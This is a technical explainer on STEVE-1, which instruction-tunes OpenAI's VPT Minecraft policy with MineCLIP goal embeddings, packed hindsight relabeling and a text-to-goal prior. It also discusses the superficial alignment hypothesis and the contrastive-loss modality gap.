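# Small-data instruction tuning of Minecraft policies pretrained on gameplay video

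## The pretrained Minecraft policy and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Small-data instruction tuning of Minecraft policies is a method for building a game-playing agent that does what a user asks. It starts from a neural network that has learned to play by imitating tens of thousands of hours of human gameplay video. This network plays roughly as people do, but it has no input for specifying a task. A second round of training, on far less data, adds that input, so the agent can act on a short text or a video clip that shows the goal. One such starting network is VPT (Video PreTraining), which OpenAI released in 2022. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, turned VPT into an agent that follows text instructions, using about 750 hours of gameplay, about 2,000 short text labels and, by their account, $60 of compute.

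Lifshitz and colleagues took the idea from language models, where a small amount of tuning had turned networks that continue text into assistants that answer requests. They argued that VPT already had "vast knowledge" of Minecraft from its pretraining, and that tuning might unlock it in the same way. The argument rests on what language-model researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that pretraining supplies nearly everything a model can do and tuning only brings it out. Minecraft is a good place to check that view because the game environment logs every item an agent collects. OpenAI also published the pretrained network, so anyone can count what it collects before and after tuning.

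### Pixels in, mouse and keyboard out

Minecraft is a 3D game made almost entirely of blocks that a player can break, collect and place. In survival mode, the player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to gather or craft whatever they need, often using items they made earlier. Hitting a tree yields logs, which make planks, which make a crafting table. With the table, a player can craft a wooden pickaxe to break stone, and stone tools are needed to get iron and eventually diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed proficient players along this chain. The median player needed 50 seconds for a crafting table, 1.2 minutes for wooden tools and 2.3 minutes for stone tools. A diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

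VPT plays through the same controls as a person. Twenty times a second, the policy (the network that chooses actions) receives the current first-person view, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and returns a probability for each action it could take next. An action specifies which keys and mouse buttons to press and how far to move the mouse. The software draws one action from those probabilities, and the game advances one step. The image is the policy's only input, so it gets no list of nearby objects and no inventory count. To craft something, it has to open a menu and drag items with the cursor.

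Baker and colleagues at first had the policy choose each key independently, which distorts human play. If players in some situation walk forward and attack half the time, and step left and drop an item the other half, such a policy will sometimes walk forward while dropping the item. The final version therefore chooses among 8,461 combinations of keys, each with or without a mouse movement, and a separate output picks one of 121 mouse movements.

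These controls defeat random exploration. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train game-playing agents, needs the agent to stumble on a reward before it can learn to repeat whatever led there. Breaking a first log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for an agent that already faces the tree. If the agent presses the attack button at random half the time, its chance of success is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}.$$

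An agent that attacks with probability 0.9 at each step succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time, while one that attacks with probability 0.99 succeeds more than half the time. So an agent with even a rough habit of holding the button down near trees is much more likely to succeed than one with no habits. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that one version of VPT, with a tree right in front of it, often gives the attack button a probability above 99.99 percent.

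Baker and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning from a randomly initialized policy, with a reward for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent never learned to collect logs reliably. This established only that one standard algorithm, using the native human controls, makes almost no progress unless it starts from a policy that already behaves somewhat like a player. Dreamer, the algorithm described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), did learn from scratch. It learns a predictive model of the game and found diamonds within 100 million steps without any human data.

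### Behavior cloning and the missing keypresses

Behavior cloning supplies such a policy. It treats acting as a prediction problem: given everything on screen up to now, which action did the human take next? For a recording with observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

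Each term penalizes the policy for giving a low probability to the player's actual keypress. The penalty is about 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The formula includes no reward or other measure of how well the policy plays. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often people take each action in a given situation, so a cloned policy copies the full mix of what players do, including their hesitation. Players press nothing in 35 percent of frames. Early versions of VPT often idled in 95 percent of frames, until Baker and colleagues deleted the idle frames from the training data.

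Language models are trained with the same kind of loss, but they predict words instead of actions. Text needs no separate labeling, because the label for each position is the next word. Gameplay video on the web lacks action labels because, as OpenAI explained in its announcement of VPT, it shows what happened on screen but not the keypresses and mouse movements that caused it. OpenAI therefore trained a second network to guess the actions.

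The company began by hiring players through the freelancing site Upwork at $20 an hour. They installed a modified copy of Minecraft that recorded the screen and every input, and mostly just played. Baker and colleagues used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes 128 consecutive frames and infers the action behind each one. This is much easier than a policy's task because the model can use later frames as well as earlier ones. If the view swings right between one frame and the next, the mouse moved right, whereas a policy given only past frames must also infer what the player intended to do. On contractor recordings held back from training, the model identified keypresses with 90.6 percent accuracy and explained 97 percent of the variance in mouse movement. (*GROOT* (2023), which introduces a later video-instructed agent, gives the model's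 accuracy as over 95 percent, but Baker and colleagues measured 90.6 percent for keypresses.) A behavior-cloned policy needed about a hundred times as much data to predict actions equally well.

A keyword search for survival-mode videos found about 270,000 hours of footage. Much of it was unusable because it showed other game modes or console versions, or had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture. Paid workers sorted 8,800 sample frames into clean and unclean, and a classifier trained on those frames removed the unclean stretches, leaving about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then processed this footage in overlapping windows to estimate the action at every frame. The labels came only from the middle half of each window, because near the end of a window the model has few later frames to use.

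Baker and colleagues used behavioral cloning on the labeled footage to train a policy with half a billion parameters, which they call the foundation model. Training took about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs. Roughly one in ten of the keypress labels could be wrong, judging by the inverse dynamics model's test score, but the policy still learned to play. The method also needed surprisingly few true labels. In a smaller experiment, the cloned policy stopped improving once the inverse dynamics model had trained on about 100 hours of contractor play, which cost roughly $2,000.

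OpenAI also released the contractor data, which proved useful beyond VPT because recordings with true keypresses are rare at this scale. Reports of its size differ depending on what they include. The inverse dynamics model used about 2,000 hours, while all the results in the VPT paper together used about 4,500. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports 2,500 hours. It attempts the diamond task from these recordings alone, without letting the agent practice in the game. Cloning at VPT's scale has also spread beyond Minecraft. *NitroGen*, a general game-playing model, learned from 40,000 hours of video across more than 1,000 games.

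### What the policy does when left alone

Baker and colleagues tested the pretrained foundation model by letting it play 2,500 one-hour episodes in fresh worlds. The model chops down trees, makes planks from the logs and sometimes turns the planks into a crafting table. It swims, hunts animals and eats them, picks berries and mushrooms, kills zombies at night and takes items from village chests. It also climbs by repeatedly jumping and quickly placing a block under itself, which players call pillar jumping.

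The foundation model rarely does the harder things. It crafted 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44. It got no further than that and made no wooden tools. Even this modest result needed a lot of data, since policies trained on less than about 5,000 hours crafted no tables.

These rates are a somewhat unreliable guide to what the network has learned. Baker and colleagues also trained two smaller versions, and the smallest, with 71 million parameters, played best before any further training and even made a few wooden tools. After all three were trained further on contractor play, however, the largest did best. Baker and colleagues favor the explanation that web footage looks slightly different from the game engine used for testing, and the largest network may have fitted the look of the footage too closely to show skills it had learned. They call the evidence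 inconclusive. If they are right, a low count in free play can mean either that the network lacks a skill or that the game's images are unfamiliar to it.

OpenAI went on to train several variants from the foundation model. The repository for OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) offers all of them for download:

- The foundation models, in three sizes, have had no further training.
- The early-game models continued behavior cloning on about 3,000 hours of web video whose titles or descriptions suggested a player starting in a new world.
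- The house models continued it on about 420 hours in which contractors had ten minutes to build a simple house.
- The reinforcement-learning models practiced in the game itself, for rewards along the path to a diamond pickaxe, which the best of them crafts in 2.5 percent of ten-minute episodes.

None of them takes instructions. A VPT policy computes the probability of an action given past frames, and there is no slot in that expression for a goal. Further training changes what the policy does by default without giving the user any choice in the matter. The reinforcement-learning model is the clearest case. Jucys and colleagues describe an almost fixed routine, in which the agent walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs and works its way down the list of items. According to *GROOT*, it goes looking for trees wherever one puts it, and it has lost most abilities that lie off the path to diamonds.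 (*GROOT* also reports that STEVE-1 started from an early-game model, which makes that variant, and not the foundation model, the proper baseline for judging what STEVE-1's tuning added.)

Baker and colleagues made one attempt to give the policy a goal. About 17,000 hours of their footage came with closed captions, and players often announce what they are about to do. They converted the captions to vectors, fed them into a mid-sized VPT policy, and trained it for four more passes over that footage. Afterwards, the sentence "I'm going to explore" made the agent travel farther, and sentences about seeds, wood or dirt made it collect more of each. Requests for flowers or hunting had no similar effect. When told to make a wooden pickaxe while holding the materials for a stone one, the agent often made the stone one anyway, as most players would at that point. Baker and colleagues judged the steering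 too weak for practical use. The policy already had skills such as chopping wood, but training on a large amount of loosely matched language did not reliably link requests to those skills.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Such cases are of wider interest because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a language model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Alignment here means tuning a model for use as an assistant, and has little to do with making AI safe. They inferred that if tuning is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

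The researchers tested the corollary on LLaMa, a language model with 65 billion parameters. They tuned it on 1,000 prompts with good answers. Three quarters of these came from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and a fiction-writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases, and as good as that of Google's Bard or better in 58 percent. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMa model tuned on 52,000 examples. In a side experiment that resembles the crafting-table case, LIMA could hold a conversation over several turns, though unevenly. Its 1,000 examples contained no dialogues, and adding 30 improved its conversations dramatically.

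Zhou and colleagues read these results as strong support for the hypothesis. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a few examples might suffice even if tuning does more than adjust style. For example, pretraining could give a network internal features so useful that it learns a skill it didn't already have from a thousand demonstrations. Preference ratings add further doubt, since people choosing between two answers reward format as well as substance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured reasoning ability directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and found that performance kept improving with more tuning examples. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

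Part of the trouble is vocabulary. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Supporters have argued variously that tuning needs little data, that it changes few parameters, or that a well-designed prompt can replace it. Critics have taken "capability" to imply that performance should level off after very little tuning, and have then shown that it does not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repair this with a single measure, the length of the shortest program that gets a pretrained model to a given level of performance. For Minecraft it is more informative to go the other way and pull the hypothesis apart into claims that different experiments can test:

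1. **The data claim.** A small tuning set is enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions.
2. **The origin claim.** What the tuned model can do comes from pretraining.
3. **The selection claim.** Tuning changes which of its existing behaviors the model produces, and does not teach it new ones.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The origin claim might hold where the data claim fails, as the caption experiment shows. The policy had learned to chop wood in pretraining, but 17,000 hours of captioned video gave only weak control over when it did so. The data claim could also hold where the selection claim fails. For example, an agent that learned in pretraining to recognize trees and steer a cursor might then learn from a few hours of demonstrations to craft a tool it had never crafted.

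The small-data claim also depends on which data one counts. STEVE-1's 2,000 text labels cover less than half an hour of play, but its policy also trained on 54 million frames, or 750 hours, of gameplay with recorded actions. That is only about one percent of VPT's pretraining footage, but it is more than many owners of the game will ever play, and it carries far more information than the labels alone.

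Testing the selection claim against a log of collected items requires distinguishing selection from acquisition. Selection means that instruction tuning makes a behavior the pretrained policy (the base policy) already produces more likely on request, while acquisition means that tuning adds a behavior the base policy did not produce. If the base policy crafts a table once every five hours and a tuned version crafts one whenever the user asks, that is selection, however large the improvement. If the tuned version makes stone tools and the base policy never did, that looks like acquisition.

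It is hard to establish that a policy never does something. If a behavior fails to appear in any of 2,500 hour-long episodes, that only makes it likely that the behavior occurs in fewer than about one episode in 800. A tuning method that raises a rate of one in 10,000 to one in two has arguably still selected an existing behavior. A behavior may also be missing because the policy had no opportunity to show it. The foundation model does not smelt iron in free play, but it stalls long before it has the furnace, ore or fuel it would need. Baker and colleagues point out that its training footage did include players at furnaces, so it may have some latent ability to smelt once it has the prerequisites. Counting items from a fresh start cannot detect such an ability. A better test is to give the untuned policy the materials and watch what it does with them.

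## Making goal-labeled training data from unlabeled play

Training a policy to pursue goals requires recordings that pair each action with the goal behind it. Gameplay recordings don't include goal labels, and the captions that Baker and colleagues tried matched the play too loosely to give much control. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore left language out of the policy's training. They represent a goal as a very short clip of gameplay taken from the recording itself, and they treat whatever the player had reached a few seconds later as what the player was trying to do. Any recording with known actions can then be given goal labels without human labeling.

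### MineCLIP: sixteen frames as one vector

STEVE-1 uses a network called MineCLIP to compress each goal clip into a vector of 512 numbers, because a raw clip would tie the goal to one tree in one particular world. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built MineCLIP for *MineDojo*, a collection of Minecraft tasks and web data. MineCLIP has one encoder for video and another for text, and training moves a clip's vector toward the vector of the words a player spoke during it.

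The training pairs came from more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, about 33 years of footage. Fan and colleagues searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's items, blocks and creatures, and kept 640,000 passages that contained one. For each passage they picked a random moment within the matching speech and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around it. The network then learned by contrast. In its usual form, the loss for clip $i$ in a batch is

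$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(v_i, t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(v_i, t_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $v_i$ is the clip's vector, $t_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th transcript, $s$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when a clip lies closer to its own transcript than to everyone else's. The video encoder therefore has to preserve what players talk about, such as cows, water or digging, and can discard details like the exact arrangement of leaves. Two clips of different people chopping different trees end up with similar vectors, so a policy trained to reach one of them has a good chance of responding sensibly to the other.

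Fan and colleagues started with OpenAI's CLIP, which matches still images to captions. They retrained only the last two layers of its encoders and added a component that merges the features of 16 frames. The Minecraft training was necessary because unmodified CLIP was useless as a guide in their experiments with animals and monsters. They suspect that Minecraft's creatures look too different from real ones.

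MineCLIP was built as a source of reward. An agent in training earned more when its latest 16 frames resembled the text of its task. To test the scores, people picked out 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four tasks, including digging a hole and finding an ocean. MineCLIP's classifications matched the human labels with F1 scores (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses) of at least 97 out of 100. For building a house, the score fell to 64 in one version of the network and 37 in the other. Agents rewarded when their frames resembled "find a nether portal" could also learn to stare at the portal without approaching it. The vector evidently records what is in view better than whether the player has acted on it.

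STEVE-1 also applies the MineCLIP encoder to shorter spans of video than the encoder was trained on. MineCLIP learned from 16 frames spread evenly over each clip, so neighboring frames were half a second to a second apart. STEVE-1 embeds 16 consecutive frames, which last 0.8 seconds at 20 frames a second. Fan and colleagues used the agent's latest frames similarly to compute rewards, and their agents learned most of the tasks, so the encoder seems to work on these shorter spans too. But 0.8 seconds is only long enough to show a brief action, such as an axe hitting a trunk, and not a task with several steps.

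### From failed attempts to hindsight goals

Hindsight relabeling comes from reinforcement learning, where it solves a problem of missing rewards. Suppose a robot has to push a block to a mark and pushes it somewhere else. It earns nothing and learns nothing. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed storing the attempt a second time, with the place where the block ended up as the goal. Under that label the attempt succeeded. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on the technique, defines the goals available for relabeling step $t$ of a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T)$ as

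$$\mathcal{G}_t = \{\phi(s_{t'}) : t \le t' \le T\},$$

where $\phi$ maps a situation to the goal it satisfies. In plain terms, anything the agent went on to reach can serve as its goal. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists four rules for choosing among visited situations: the last one in the episode, a random later one, a random one from anywhere in the episode, or a random one from the agent's whole history. STEVE-1 follows the second rule, with a limit on how much later the goal can be.

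Lifshitz and colleagues dropped the reward. Their policy does not practice in the game during training, and it learns by behavior cloning, as VPT did, except that it now predicts each action from the frames so far and the goal. This changes what the policy learns. Write $\pi(a \mid o)$ for how often players in the data take action $a$ after seeing $o$, and $z$ for the goal. With enough data, cloning on relabeled recordings converges on

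$$\pi(a \mid o, z) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{p(z \mid o, a)}{p(z \mid o)},$$

which is Bayes' rule. The fraction measures how much more likely the goal becomes once the player takes the action. Say that players facing a tree attack it 40 percent of the time, and that a clip of a breaking log follows half of those attacks but only 5 percent of the other actions. The clip then follows 23 percent of the time overall, and a policy pursuing it should attack with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 / 0.23$, or about 87 percent.

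The formula implies, for the selection claim, that relabeling alone can only reweight the behavior in the tuning data, because an action that nobody takes there has zero probability whatever the goal. But if the recordings include skills that VPT lacked, the same loss trains the policy to acquire them. Relabeling also doesn't measure how well people reached a goal, so the policy imitates their detours and lucky breaks too.

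### Packing several goals into one segment

Ordinary relabeling attaches one goal to a stretch of play. Lifshitz and colleagues put several stretches, each with its own goal, into one training sequence, and call the result packed hindsight relabeling. It works as follows:

1. Take 640 consecutive steps from a recorded episode, or 32 seconds of play.
2. From the start of the segment, jump ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200, and mark the place as a goal time. Keep jumping from each goal time to the next until the end of the segment.
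3. Compute the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames that end at each goal time.
4. Label every step with the embedding that belongs to the next goal time.

The jumps average 107.5 steps, so a segment holds about six goals. In an invented example, the jumps come out as 90, 140, 60, 180, 100 and 70 steps, and the goal times therefore fall at steps 90, 230, 290, 470, 570 and 640:

| Steps | What the player does | Goal for every step in the row |
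|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | crosses a meadow to an oak | frames 75–90, trunk filling the view |
| 91–230 | chops two logs | frames 215–230, second log breaking |
| 231–290 | turns away and looks around | frames 275–290, view sweeping over grass |
| 291–470 | walks to a pond and swims | frames 455–470, water at eye level |
| 471–570 | climbs out and digs | frames 555–570, dirt block breaking |
| 571–640 | digs deeper | frames 625–640, earth on all sides |

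At step 100, the policy has to predict the player's next action from the first 100 frames and the embedding of a log breaking about six seconds later. At step 231, the goal changes abruptly to a view of grass, and the player's action changes with it. The labeling adds these goals without changing the recorded frames or actions.

Early in each row of the table, the goal lies some distance ahead, and the policy has to learn what leads to it. In the last 16 steps, the player is already inside the goal clip, so the embedding describes what is happening on screen at that moment. This applies to about one step in seven on average, and to the whole stretch if the jump is only 15 steps. STEVE-1 therefore trains partly on reaching outcomes and partly on doing what the clip shows, which helps explain how a clip of swimming can work as an instruction to swim.

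Packing several goals into each training sequence prepares the agent for a change of instructions. VPT's predictions depend on a memory of earlier frames. If every training sequence had a single goal, that memory would always come from play directed at the current goal. Training would then include nothing like a user having the agent chop wood and then asking for dirt. Packed sequences each contain about five changes of goal.

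Lifshitz and colleagues trained the main agent on 160 million frames, counting repeats. At one goal per 107.5 frames, that comes to roughly 1.5 million goal-labeled stretches. Training the policy does not use the 2,000 text labels that STEVE-1 is known for.

### Adding the goal to VPT

VPT processes the game in two stages. An image network (a ResNet) converts frame $o_t$ into a list of features $x_t$, and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads the features of the current and earlier frames and outputs action probabilities. STEVE-1 inserts one operation between the stages:

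$$x_t \;\rightarrow\; x_t + W z_t + b.$$

Here $z_t$ is the goal embedding for step $t$, $W$ is a matrix that converts it to the size of the frame features, and $b$ is a constant vector. During one stretch, the goal adds the same shift to the features of every frame, and the transformer learns to act differently depending on the shift. $W$ and $b$ are the only new parts in a network of 248 million parameters, but training also adjusts all of VPT's own weights, so the policy could still change substantially.

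The loss is the cloning loss from pretraining with the goals added to the condition:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\; z_1, \dots, z_t)\big].$$

The policy's only information about future frames comes from the goal $z_t$, a compressed view of one future moment. Using the goal can lower the policy's loss when it helps predict the player's next keypress. If the goal adds nothing to what the past frames already reveal, the policy can ignore it without increasing its loss. Lifshitz and colleagues also blank the goal for a random tenth of the training examples, so that the same network can act without one.

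STEVE-1 trained its main agent on four A40 GPUs. The $60 in its abstract is the price of renting a different machine, with eight A10G GPUs, for 12 hours at Amazon's discounted rates for spare capacity in May 2023. That price covers the tuning run but not the pretraining of VPT and MineCLIP.

### Fifty-four million frames of play

The recordings come from two sources. Contractors recorded about 39 million frames, or 540 hours. Lifshitz and colleagues took these equally from three of OpenAI's collections, in which players had 10 to 20 minutes to build a house from scratch, build one from random starting materials, or obtain a diamond pickaxe. As in VPT's training, they removed the frames in which the player did nothing.

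These collections are relevant to whether instruction tuning selects skills the policy already has or teaches it new ones. They show people making stone and iron tools, with every keypress recorded, whereas the foundation model never got past the crafting table in free play. If STEVE-1 can do something its base policy could not, these 540 hours are an obvious possible source of that skill.

The other 15 million frames, about 210 hours, show VPT agents playing by themselves. For each episode, Lifshitz and colleagues randomly picked two VPT models from a pool of five: a foundation model, an early-game model, a house builder and two models trained by reinforcement learning. At every step, the software had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching models and a 1 in 750 chance of spinning the agent by a random angle. It also sometimes wiped the agent's memory. Episodes average about 6,600 steps, so a typical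 one contains six or seven switches and nearly nine spins. The two reinforcement-learning models were never paired because they behave so similarly that switching between them would have changed little.

According to Lifshitz and colleagues, the interruptions add data in which the agent changes task spontaneously, and this makes the tuned agent easier to steer. The reason may be that the loss rewards predicting the next action. People tend to continue what they are doing, so in ordinary play the past few seconds predict the next action well, and a policy trained only on such play could ignore the goal and still predict nearly as well. When the software replaces an agent that is building a house with a model that heads straight for the nearest tree, the past frames become misleading, and a goal clip from after the switch is the best available evidence of what comes next. This explanation is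 plausible but untested, since none of the published ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient) leaves out the interruptions or the generated play.

### How far ahead a goal can be

Lifshitz and colleagues trained four versions of the policy with maximum jumps of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, keeping the minimum at 15. Performance was best at around 200 steps and declined beyond that, which they attribute to noise. A player's current keypress is much less related to where they will be in twenty seconds than to where they will be in three, so the policy gains less from using distant goals.

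The test favored short goals, though, because it measured collecting dirt, wood and seeds and traveling far, which the agent can do by repeating one simple activity. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that a higher limit might improve performance on longer tasks but hurt it on short ones. So 200 steps suits the tasks they measured, but it may not be the best horizon for Minecraft in general.

Currently, no goal in training is more than 10 seconds away. Breaking a log fits within that limit because it takes about three seconds of continuous attack, but the median proficient player took 50 seconds to get a crafting table from a fresh start. The agent can still be given a clip of a finished table as its goal, but no training example shows a player with empty hands pursuing that goal. Users also tend to leave a goal in place for longer than any goal lasted in training. The standard evaluation keeps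 one instruction in place for 3,000 steps, and the agent copes when the instruction calls for something it can do repeatedly.

### Goals nobody had

Randomly chosen goal times don't depend on what the player was trying to do. In the invented example above, the goal for steps 231 to 290 is a view sweeping over grass, which no player sets out to achieve. Other random clips show a player in mid-jump. Lifshitz and colleagues chose random times because they are simple and cover the reachable goals evenly, and they left more selective methods for others to explore.

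In *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that random cuts can split one skill across two stretches or lump two skills into one. To find natural boundaries, their method runs an early-game VPT model, which takes no goals, over a recording and measures how badly it predicts each action. The predictions are good while a player keeps chopping, but the error jumps when the player stops and goes after a sheep. The method cuts the recording wherever the error exceeds its running average by a set threshold. It also cuts at certain events in the game's log, because crafting an item involves no abrupt change in mouse movement that would show up in the error.

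Deng and colleagues retrained STEVE-1 on recordings cut this way, with its minimum and maximum lengths unchanged, and compared it with the original on 12 short tasks. They report an average improvement of 52.1 percent. That figure is the mean of the relative gains on each task, so a rise from 19 to 48 percent counts as a gain of more than 150 percent. It also omits two tasks on which the original scored zero or almost zero. The average success rate over all 12 tasks rises from about 41 to 54 percent. This is still a considerable gain from moving the cuts, and it suggests that choosing goal times at random had limited STEVE-1's performance. VPT may also detect some boundaries between activities before it is trained on goals, although the average combines results from cuts based on its errors and cuts based on the game's log.

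Even with better boundaries, a clip of an outcome does not show how to reach it. A view from the top of a tower, for example, does not show whether the player built the tower from dirt or climbed one that someone else had built. The policy has to infer the steps from its training data, and it does so only over the short distances that the data cover.

The policy can also follow a clip too literally. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 a clip of a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks, although a person would easily see that the player was trying to break one. Hindsight relabeling uses the result of a stretch of play as its goal, whatever the player intended. If a stretch ends with such a clip, the block is still intact at the end, and the policy had learned to reproduce that ending.

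### Relabeling with sentences

A language model could instead describe in words what the player achieved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, using Craftax-Classic, a much simpler survival game on a grid. Its 17 actions include single commands for making a pickaxe or placing a table, tasks that take a long series of mouse movements in Minecraft. Each step also comes with a sentence listing what the agent faces, what is nearby and what it carries.

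After the agent plays, the language model Qwen3-8B reads the log and proposes instructions that the agent could have been following. For example, a failed attempt to make a sword that ended with a pile of wood can be relabeled as a successful attempt to collect wood. The software compares an embedding of each game step with an embedding of the instruction and gives a reward when the two are similar enough. The policy learns from these rewards by reinforcement learning over 10 million steps, without any reward from the game itself. The proposed instructions go into a small store, from which the agent draws its next tasks. Because the language model sometimes misdescribes what happened, Zhang and colleagues add instructions generated by fixed rules.

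The agent succeeded 33.1 percent of the time, averaged over the game's 22 standard instructions. It completed about 10 of them at least occasionally, compared with fewer than four for the alternatives, including one that learned from the game's true success signals. It placed a table in 96 percent of attempts and made a wooden pickaxe in 77 percent, while none of the alternatives managed either. It also followed reworded instructions better than they did. However, the store held only 10 instructions, and the agent tended to lose skills it rarely practiced. The alternative that learned from true success signals also did better on "wake up".

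These results show that describing in writing what a failed attempt did achieve can turn it into useful training data where the game provides a reliable text log. They do not establish that sentences make better goals than video clips, because none of the alternatives relabeled its experience with video embeddings. The agent also learned by practicing, which STEVE-1's policy never did.

Sentences can describe a whole task without incidental details such as weather and scenery. "Make a wooden pickaxe" covers everything from the first tree to the finished tool, whereas a 0.8-second clip misses nearly all of that sequence and includes the scenery. Users also type sentences, so STEVE-1 needs an additional network to convert text into a video embedding. Lifshitz and colleagues tried to remove that network by training the policy with text embeddings as goals, either alone or mixed with video goals.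 Both versions followed text less well than the policy trained on video goals alone. But only about 2 percent of the data had text labels, even after they had matched more clips to text automatically, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a policy would do if every stretch of play came with a good description.

Producing those descriptions for Minecraft would be the hard part. STEVE-1's recordings consist of pixels and keypresses, so a model would have to watch the video to describe it. Lifshitz and colleagues mention two earlier projects that relabeled trajectories with vision-language models, one of which first tuned its model on trajectories that people had labeled. A single pass over STEVE-1's data would need about half a million descriptions, and each mistake would teach the policy a wrong meaning for a phrase. A MineCLIP embedding takes less work to produce, and it always comes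 from something that happened in the recording.

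## Turning text into goals with 2,000 labels

STEVE-1's policy learned with embeddings of video clips as its goals, but a typed instruction such as "get dirt" comes without a clip. MineCLIP's text encoder can turn the instruction into a vector of the same length. Using that vector directly as the goal is risky because text and video embeddings tend to lie in different regions of their shared space. STEVE-1 therefore uses a small extra network, the prior, to turn the text embedding into one that a matching clip might have. STEVE-1 trains this network with the 2,000 text labels.

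### Why text embeddings make poor goals

*Mind the Gap* (2022) reported this separation in CLIP, the model from which Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupied two non-overlapping regions, although CLIP had been trained to match them.

The contrastive loss permits this because it only compares similarities with one another. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between clip $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for the scaling constant. Adding the same number $k$ to every similarity changes nothing:

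$$\frac{e^{(s_{ii}+k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{ij}+k)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

A clip with a similarity of 0.3 to its own text and 0.1 to all others therefore has the same loss as one with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. In CLIP, $\tau$ ended up near 0.01. At that value, a difference of 0.2 gives each wrong text $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, of the right text's weight. The loss is almost zero, so training does little to bring the clip and its text any closer.

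Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that the loss also pushes the two groups apart. They trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. With $\tau$ = 0.01, the encoders' outputs overlapped at first and then separated immediately, so neither the type of data nor the starting weights can have caused the gap. *Mind the Gap* traces the gap to random starting weights and holds that the loss only preserves it. These experiments concern CLIP-style models in general, but MineCLIP probably has a similar gap because it started from CLIP and was trained with the same kind of loss.

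STEVE-1's policy converts each goal into a shift of its frame features, and it learned this conversion only from video embeddings. Because of the gap between text and video embeddings, a text embedding could produce a shift that the rest of the network never received in training.

Research on image generation gives an idea of the damage from giving text embeddings to a model trained on image embeddings. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced unCLIP, the method behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Its decoder generates a picture from a CLIP image embedding. Ramesh and colleagues scored small versions by FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The decoder scored 16.55 with text embeddings and 7.99 when a prior first converted the text into an image embedding.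 Another decoder, trained on text embeddings from the start, scored 9.16. Text embeddings were therefore usable by a decoder trained on them, and most of the damage came from switching inputs after training. The prior's advantage over the text-trained decoder was small. People preferred its pictures 57 percent of the time for realism and 53 percent for matching the caption, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

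Lifshitz and colleagues compared their prior only with policies trained on text embeddings, and those policies followed text less well. They did not report how the video-trained policy behaves when given a raw text embedding, so how much skipping the prior hurts performance in Minecraft is unknown.

### From text to goal to actions

A sentence also fits many clips. "Chop a tree" describes an oak in sunlight and a spruce in snow, seen from any angle, and each of these views has its own embedding. STEVE-1 therefore treats the goal as something to draw from a probability distribution, and takes this structure from unCLIP:

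$$p(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{text}) = p(\text{goal} \mid \text{text}) \times p(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{goal}).$$

The prior supplies the first factor and the policy the second. To act on an instruction, the software samples a goal embedding from the prior, and the policy then chooses actions conditioned on that embedding.

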